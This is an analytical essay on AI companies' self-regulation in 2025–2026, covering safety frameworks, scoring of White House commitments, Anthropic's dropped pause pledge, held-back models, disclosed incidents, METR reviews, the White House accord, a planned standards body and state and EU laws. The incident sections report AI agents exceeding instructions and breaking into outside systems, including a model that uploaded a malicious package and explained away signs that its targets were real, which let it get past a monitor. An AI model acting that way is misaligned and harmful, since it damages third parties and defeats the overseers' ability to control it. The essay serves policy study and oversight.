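xAI's framework of August 2025 contains an unusually plain example. If a model lies more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty, xAI may not deploy it. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company released a model called Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 percent. xAI said that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies'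 safety policies, replied that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that carry out tasks on their own. If xAI meant to exempt coding models, it could have written that into the framework a week earlier.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. It may have been more honest, but a threshold on a single public test also gives a developer a reason to train for that test.

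The clause at least met the first requirement of a usable rule, since an outsider could tell that xAI had broken it. Vaguer clauses are harder to enforce, even through public criticism. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found no ambiguity. Although the boiler code's interpreting committee had allowed a competitor to misuse it, Hydrolevel could at least appeal to someone, whereas OpenAI wrote its rule, interpreted it and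 judged its own compliance.

Google's framework requires new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". That same month Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the tests on the older model still applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documents. The Midas Project suspects from the timing that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is a reasonable inference.

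### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check whether companies had kept their promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 to show that it had done what the indicator described, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

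The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they made no such models |
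| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research harms to society | 55% | Only two showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only two covered every risk the commitment named |
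| Work on society's problems | 35% | None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The paper gives two averages for weight security because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and at 100 percent in another. With either average, this promise had the least public evidence behind it. Anthropic was the only leading developer to describe a programme for detecting insider threats.

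The reporting scores show that every company published what its model could do, which also helps to sell it, but fewer than a third published their safety evaluations. Responsible Care had a similar record. It reduced accidents that cost members money but not emissions that mostly harmed other people.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The two comparisons are largely the same, because the July signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection, which scored 37 percent.

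This looks like the opposite of the adverse selection in the American chemical association, whose members polluted more than comparable non-members. But King and Lenox had emissions data for both groups, while the AI scores depend on what each company chose to publish. Large companies that sell models directly also have more to publish and more staff to write it up.

A low score can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence, and a company has good reason not to explain in detail how it protects its model weights. Some promises also made little sense for some signatories. Meta scored zero on weight security, but it was giving away the weights of its Llama models, and several other signatories hardly developed models at all.

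High scores need the same caution. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the child-protection point for a partnership with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also have no baseline. OpenAI might have red-teamed GPT-4's successors just as thoroughly if it had promised the White House nothing. The study does establish that, for a typical signatory that had neither joined the Forum nor signed in the first round, nobody outside the company could confirm even half of the promised actions. Its most useful recommendation, which would take little effort to follow, is that companies report six months after signing what they have done about each promise and what they changed because of it.

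### When rivals do not match a promise

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability and the company could not put the matching safeguards in place. This was the strongest promise any developer had made, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026.

Gallagher quotes a reason given by Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy: the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

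Karnofsky's reason rests on a real defect in self-checking. When a test result can stop a company's main product, the people who run the test will feel pressure that distorts the result, and a harsher consequence makes the distortion worse. But this is a reason to give the test to someone else, as Gujarat did when it stopped factories from choosing their own auditors. Anthropic instead kept running the test itself and removed the consequence.

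The new policy commits Anthropic to publishing a roadmap of its safety work and producing risk reports every three to six months, and gives its top executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto major advances. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz argued that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. He called the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He expected it to influence what Anthropic does and praised its emphasis on protecting weights against insiders, but said that everything in it now depends on trust. In October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility.

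A promise to pause alone is hard to keep. Suppose a developer values the lower risk from a delay at 20. If its rival also delays, the developer loses 10, because its sales are only postponed. If the rival carries on and takes its customers, the developer loses 60. A developer that secretly carries on while its rival waits gains 10 for each week before the rival finds out.

| | Rival delays | Rival carries on |
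|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 60 = −40 |
| Developer carries on | 10 for each undetected week | 0 |

A developer that promises to delay whatever its rival does will lose 40 if the rival goes ahead. Both developers would gain from a promise to delay together, but each would keep it only if the other could detect cheating within a week. In the ten-firm example, a firm gained by quitting whatever the others did. Here the cost of being careful depends on what competitors do, so Kaplan's complaint is sound, though less persuasive for short delays, which lose fewer customers. If delaying alone cost 15 instead of 60, the developer would do it without any agreement.

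Some frameworks allow developers to relax their safety commitments in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

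The clause is more honest than a pledge that nobody expects to survive competition, and because OpenAI must announce any adjustment, outsiders have something to check. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. If several developers adopted similar clauses, the least careful of them could lead the rest to relax their safeguards, each citing the others. Gallagher expects frameworks that companies write for themselves to converge on the weakest rules. There is no evidence of that yet, though the strictest rule has disappeared.

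### Models that companies held back

Anthropic says it had models of its powerful Mythos class the same month it dropped the pledge to pause. It first offered them only to selected partners, so those partners could repair their software, and did not release a Mythos-class model generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Amodei told the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that this had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. He also pointed to filters against biological weapons that are strict enough to block legitimate biologists, which competitors use as a selling point against Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the exchange and accepts that Anthropic gave something up by taking these steps, but adds that other considerations forced the decision in several cases.

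OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. The following week it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

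Both companies described further restraint in November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian article on interviews by the news site Axios, reports that staff at the two companies considered some unreleased models more capable than anything on the market and harder to control. They were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. OpenAI confirmed that it had paused some training and that its new safety requirements could delay releases. Anthropic had suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, adds that Anthropic now monitors the remaining web-search tests in real time.

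On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) summarises his essay. He said that no incident had caused the delay and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its security work by January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from building capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, which would make up part of the lost time.

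These decisions are evidence that companies will give up some revenue for safety, but the amounts were limited. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to professional users on 17 November, seven weeks after it delayed GPT-6.1, and neither company announced a general halt. Delaying a release also does nothing about a dangerous model that the developer's own staff use every day. Anthropic acknowledged this when it told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk. Anthropic's delay to pretraining is therefore the more serious step, since it postpones building the model as well as selling it.

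The timing makes it hard to know what caused the restraint. The companies had endorsed a slowdown in an accord that September, and Amodei asked Congress for a law in his essay, saying that voluntary measures were insufficient and only a law could make everyone comply. The bargaining model of regulatory threat predicts voluntary effort at such a moment, and the 33/50 programme shows how quickly that effort can level off.

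### Reporting their own incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It later said four services had been affected, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July reported three incidents among 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. In each, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a partner's faulty setup had connected it, and it broke into outside organisations' systems.

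Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. In August, while assembling records for an outside investigator, the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious. The company also withdrew part of its July account, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling their surroundings a simulation. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly.

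In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic replayed the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a re-creation of a similar test, it took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

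No law required Anthropic to publish this much detail, and few industries report on themselves so frankly. A chemical maker that found four leaks nobody else had noticed would not usually publish its control-room logs. One company's disclosure also prompted another to look, which is how peers are supposed to influence each other. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, rightly cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

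The episode also shows the limits of letting a company examine itself. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. Its testing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's first explanation was also the one that reflected best on its models. Calvin complains that the company repeated this explanation in a letter to Congress and only later walked it back.

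### What outside reviewers could confirm

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier models, has looked further inside these companies than any other outside group that publishes its findings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of risks from AI agents inside their own organisations, which it published as the *Frontier Risk Report*. It has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research.

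Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic considers the models unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and the expected harm from known misalignment low. It also considers severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed very unlikely. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

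In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

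Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. AI models might be safe because their developers are careful or because the models can't yet do much harm, and only the first kind of safety lasts as models become more capable, which is happening fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), an accompanying study estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping.

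| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report only | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | Four researchers at the company for 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto or redact any of it | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | The most important evidence for the estimated speed-up |
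| Finding on the models of July 2026 | Risk probably low, but poorly demonstrated | Risk low, but an early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

Unlike the October reviewers, the November team could test the company's claims against its raw records, but its readers could not. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the missing evidence was proprietary and might have helped competitors speed up their own research. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to show the evidence to a government agency bound to secrecy. For now, readers have to take METR's word, and METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access.

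Anthropic deserves some credit. It let the October review appear without redactions although the reviewers had called its case inadequate, and it says it will give six METR staff access like an employee's. It also agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of the hacking incidents, with permission for staff to share confidential information. METR's judgments of Anthropic are public, unlike INPO's ratings of nuclear plants, which were never published. But INPO was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. METR can only publish, and access for groups like it still depends on company policies, as Mother Jones notes.

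### How far the industry meets the conditions

The frontier AI industry meets some of the conditions that help an industry police itself. There are few leading American developers, and the Frontier Model Forum's six members already share information. The developers watch one another closely, as the sequence of disclosures in July showed. They also share a reputation to some degree, because people who read that an AI system has attacked a hospital may not care which company trained it. Barnett and King measured that effect in the chemical industry through share prices, but nobody can yet repeat their test properly on the frontier developers. Anthropic's shares, for example, have been publicly traded only since 19 November.

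AI developers only partly share a reputation, however. A chemical company that ran a safer plant won few customers by doing so, but an AI developer can advertise its models as the careful choice and may gain business from a rival's scandal. This gives each developer a useful private reason to make its own models safe, but weakens its interest in supporting safety at other companies.

AI developers also stand to gain far more from speed than chemical or nuclear companies do. An American utility with a safe reactor does not lose its customers to another utility that finished a little sooner. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public. In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. They predicted that companies would drop these commitments once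 they became inconvenient.

Self-regulation also has trouble with newcomers. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, which did not include DeepSeek or Moonshot, two well-known Chinese developers of open-weight models. Anybody can download the weights of such a model, and its developer cannot withdraw it or force users to keep its safeguards. If a careful company delays a release, its customers can move to an open-weight model, and the company's industry association has no power over that model's developer. INPO had a similar problem with new reactor firms, but those firms still needed a licence from the state.

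Finally, the harm that worries people most would fall largely on outsiders. As in the ten-firm example, an industry has no reason of its own to spend more on a precaution than its members would save. A developer can lose no more than the whole company, but a catastrophe could cost the public far more. Even a perfectly disciplined association of AI developers would therefore do too little to prevent one unless the law made its members liable for more of the damage.

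### Two readings of the record

On the favourable reading, promises have changed how these companies work. Since 2023 companies have signed the White House and Seoul commitments, and by 2025, on a count that Gallagher cites, 12 had published or updated a safety framework within the year. The frameworks created tests, reports and people responsible for them, which is what Gunningham and Rees mean by institutionalised responsibility. When models became dangerous enough to matter, companies delayed them, disclosed their failures and let in outside reviewers. Flexible policies may suit a field in which nobody can predict the right safeguard a year ahead.

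On the less favourable reading, the companies keep the promises that suit them. When keeping a promise became burdensome, xAI relied on an exemption, OpenAI relied on an ambiguity, and Google relied at first on tests of an older model. By Gallagher's account, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to satisfy state law, and soon afterwards it removed the most demanding promise of all. The delays of late 2026 came only after the companies' models had broken into other people's systems and governments had begun to threaten binding rules.

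Anthropic withheld its Mythos models for months while it was giving up its pledge to pause, so a broken promise does not prove that a company doesn't care about safety. The delays don't prove that promises work either, because neither the old pledge nor Anthropic's current policy required them. In both cases the written promise predicted little about what the company did. Managers decided when the time came, and on the evidence so far they will accept delays of weeks or a few months, but not an open-ended pause that lets a rival take the lead.

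The next evidence will come in January, when Anthropic must decide whether its security work is good enough to begin pretraining. If it waits longer while a competitor moves ahead, that will be the strongest evidence yet for the favourable reading of these promises.

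## Judging the 2026 accord, the planned standards body and the laws behind them

Each frontier AI developer interpreted and checked most of its own safety promises. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a common body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modeled it on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers, which works under a federal agency. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he expected companies to provide most of the funding, because the testers would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he was open to a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organization but wanted the US government to back it.

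The government was already restraining developers by other means. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite two legal scholars who call this approach "presidential regulation" and think it is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The restrictions did at least show developers that the government could act against them without a new law.

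The White House also considered a regulator run jointly with industry, and officials drafted an executive order for it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft never won enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

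So the three companies went ahead alone, and OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that they were working together. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, still appears to be a plan. Some news aggregators have since described it as launched, but neither the companies nor any established news outlet seems to have announced a launch by 5 December.

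On 29 September six chief executives and senior officers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Zuckerberg and Huang signed too, although they had opposed the regulator. Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set deadlines.

### What the accord asks for

The accord runs to two pages, including one of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

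1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets any problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
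4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duty, though the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the president's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

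A White House statement of 3 December, which CNA (2026) reported, gives these dates:

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls on models that enter systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
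| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

Oddly, companies are to hire an auditor a month before they have to settle the minimum standards that the auditor will presumably apply. This may be harmless if the auditor spends January learning how the company works. It would be more worrying if the auditor helped write the standards and then judged their quality.

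The phrase "operating as intended" limits what an audit can find, because the company decides what it intends. If a developer sets its monitoring software to read one in every thousand tasks that an AI agent performs inside the company, an auditor who confirms that rate can truthfully report that the software is operating as intended. The accord does not require the auditor to assess whether that rate is enough to catch a misbehaving agent, and Responsible Care's certificates had the same limit.

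The four layers closely resemble the way listed American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But in finance, the law backs each layer. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the audit committee, not the managers, responsible for hiring and paying the outside auditor. It also created a board to inspect audit firms and made it a crime, punishable by prison, for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. Auditors also work from common accounting standards. The AI accord has a similar structure but no such standards, inspectors or penalties.

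Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The accord also doesn't specify who may dismiss the auditor, whether anyone outside the company will see the report, or what happens if the report is bad. It meets part of one of the conditions for a trustworthy audit drawn from Gujarat's factories and INPO, since the auditor reports to the board. The accord does name sensible things to examine. Unauthorised hacking had embarrassed several signatories that summer, and the accord covers training as well as deployment, so a company can't wait until a product launch to start monitoring.

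Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, and they might have refused a more demanding one. When companies have to agree on a single document, the most reluctant one has a large say in how much it requires.

### What the authority would do

The plan for the standards authority is more ambitious than the accord and less settled. As 李 describes it, the authority would

- support outside testing of models before their release;
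- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors and the people who work for them.

Each of these would fill a gap. Developers have disclosed incidents in whatever form they chose. If a common body had interpreted OpenAI's framework, the company could not have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex by announcing that its own wording was ambiguous. Certification would matter most for the accord, which requires an auditor but sets no qualifications for one.

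The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but people involved in the plan doubt that it has the money and expertise to keep up. Some want the authority to run its own tests in addition to CAISI's. Nobody has settled how the two would divide the work, who could join, or what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. Reports of the plan do not make clear how members would vote.

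Voting matters because the authority would mainly oversee its own founders. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled it, they would in effect decide who could audit them, and a firm that wrote harsh reports might struggle to renew its certificate. NASD, FINRA's predecessor, had to accept independent public representation in its governance after it failed to police its own dealers. The AI authority could give outsiders a majority on its board and on the committee that certifies auditors from the start.

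The working group has discussed well-known outsiders for the senior posts, including, according to 李, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. The list may mean little, since the companies had not contacted some of the people on it at the time. But few groups can both understand these models and publish unwelcome findings about them, and the authority would not serve the public by hiring their leaders away.

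A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum gave 李 a more basic objection, that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new institution in response to worry about a risk. The authority's closest precedent is probably the North American power industry's reliability council before 2005, which could not make companies follow its standards. Because those standards already existed when Congress gave them legal force, the government did not have to write them from scratch. That is the best argument for starting the authority now, and it also supports treating the authority as preparation for a law.

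### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them", who takes part and whose interests the rules protect.

That same week, Sam Altman of OpenAI defended coordination in general, without answering Gomez directly. He said it was great for the industry to come together and make sure it had enough time to do this safely, and that people get very scared at any hint that some companies might not do the right thing. His remarks explain why the companies want to cooperate, but they do not address Gomez's complaint about who gets to take part.

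The complaint has two parts, one stronger than the other. One is that the standards could shut out smaller competitors, as has happened elsewhere. The boiler code's committee helped a dominant manufacturer condemn Hydrolevel's fuel cutoff, and licensed professions have a long record of rules that raise their members' incomes. Under the reported plan, however, Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, so the early burden would fall on the founders. A small developer has more reason to object that the founders could write tests around their own products, and that these tests might bind everyone else once their models became capable enough. Gomez and the companies he accuses all have commercial interests here.

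The other part is harder for the laboratories to answer, because three competitors that agree to delay their strongest products are agreeing to restrict output, and antitrust law is particularly hostile to that. They may have excellent reasons, but those are not a reliable defence. Government supervision would help. In 1975 the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not reach the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. An authority without federal oversight would not have that protection. With open procedures, it should be fairly safe publishing test methods or certifying auditors, but not coordinating a slowdown.

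The founders could reduce both worries by giving outsiders protections that Hydrolevel lacked. They could put draft standards out for public comment and bar developers' employees from voting on complaints about rivals. A company with an unusual design could pass by showing that the design was as safe as one that met the standard, as South Carolina allows for unusual boilers.

### Laws that turn frameworks into duties

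Several governments already treat a developer's published safety framework as something more than a promise.

| Law | When it applies | What it adds to a company's own framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not retaliate against whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Companies that sign the code send their framework to the European Commission's AI Office and follow it |
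| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A large developer must publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |

SB 53 is a thin form of enforced self-regulation. The law lists subjects that a developer's framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous and whether it uses outside evaluators. Unlike in Ayres and Braithwaite's version, no agency has to approve the framework. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

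This gives a company's lawyers an obvious reason to promise the state as little as the law allows. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, takes this as proof that a developer will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Even so, the law is useful where a framework contains a definite clause. Had SB 53 been in force in August 2025, xAI's breach of its own honesty threshold would have been a matter for the state's attorney general as well as a subject of criticism by bloggers. The law did apply when the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose in February 2026.

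The fines are small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in under eleven minutes, so a fine of that size will not deter it from a release it badly wants to make, though the investigation, the discovery of internal emails and the publicity might.

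The European penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For the same developer, 3 percent would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter calls for outside evaluators in many cases and sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm.

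Europe therefore comes closest to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind, with company-written rules, an official who reads them and a large penalty in reserve. As in every scheme of this kind, the weak point is the regulator's knowledge. The AI Office has to know enough about models built in California to judge whether a framework is good or only sounds plausible.

Illinois was the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large developers. Its audits start in 2028, about a year after the accord's deadline for signatories to hire their auditors. New generations of models appear within months of each other, so the first compulsory American audit may cover models that nobody has designed yet.

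### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a broken promise even where no AI law applies, because federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigations may find no violations.

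Facebook's history shows how this power works. In 2012 the FTC completed a settlement of charges that the company had broken its privacy promises to users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The FTC usually responds to a first broken promise with an order, and heavy penalties follow if the company violates it. Facebook's penalty came seven years after its order, which would be a long delay in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

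The FTC protects consumers, so it may struggle to enforce a promise that mainly protects other people. A customer who bought access to a model because its developer advertised careful testing has a straightforward complaint. A law about deceived buyers applies less clearly to someone whose hospital was hacked by that model and who had never heard of the developer's framework.

Punishing broken promises also encourages companies to make vague ones, because a company that promises nothing specific cannot break its word. Lawyers will prefer "we aim to" to "we will", and the commitment on board committees in the White House statement already says "aim to". State laws deal with this better than the FTC can, because they require developers to publish a framework.

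### A self-regulatory organisation with a law behind it

Hassabis's original proposal and Thomas's, which he made in a comparison with FINRA, would both need an act of Congress. The statute would require any company that trained a model above some level of capability or computing power to join the body. The body could write rules, inspect members and fine them, and a federal agency would have the power to approve the rules and review the punishments.

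This fixes the worst problem with the planned authority, which is that any member can leave, because nobody could resign under a statute. FINRA collects its budget from more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. An AI body with six members and a budget of $300 million would collect an average of $50 million from each, so it would lose about a sixth of its income if one resigned in anger.

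But compulsory membership does not make capture less likely. With six members, every inspector would know every company and probably hope to work for one of them. Public seats on the board, a ban on inspectors moving straight to a company they had inspected, and an agency with competent staff would all help. The FAA's oversight of Boeing showed how much a thinly staffed agency can miss. If CAISI lacks the money to test the models now, it also lacks the money to oversee a body that does, so a statutory SRO would save the government less than it seems to.

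### Licensed auditors that compete

Government could instead license several private auditors or regulators and require each developer to use one. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version they call regulatory markets, in which the state would define the outcome it wanted and private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way to achieve it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, whose policy director AP interviewed for *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers.

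Competition would give auditors a reason to invent better tests, and no single body could become the incumbents' club that Gomez fears. But a developer that chose its own auditor would have an incentive to pick the most lenient. Gujarat's factories did roughly that, and an AI version would need the safeguards that researchers tried there. The state would also have to measure each auditor's results, which is possible for some risks but not others. A second team can repeat a test of how often a model helps with a cyberattack. Nobody can observe whether an auditor cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, so the state could not tell which auditors deserved to keep their licences.

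### Direct regulation

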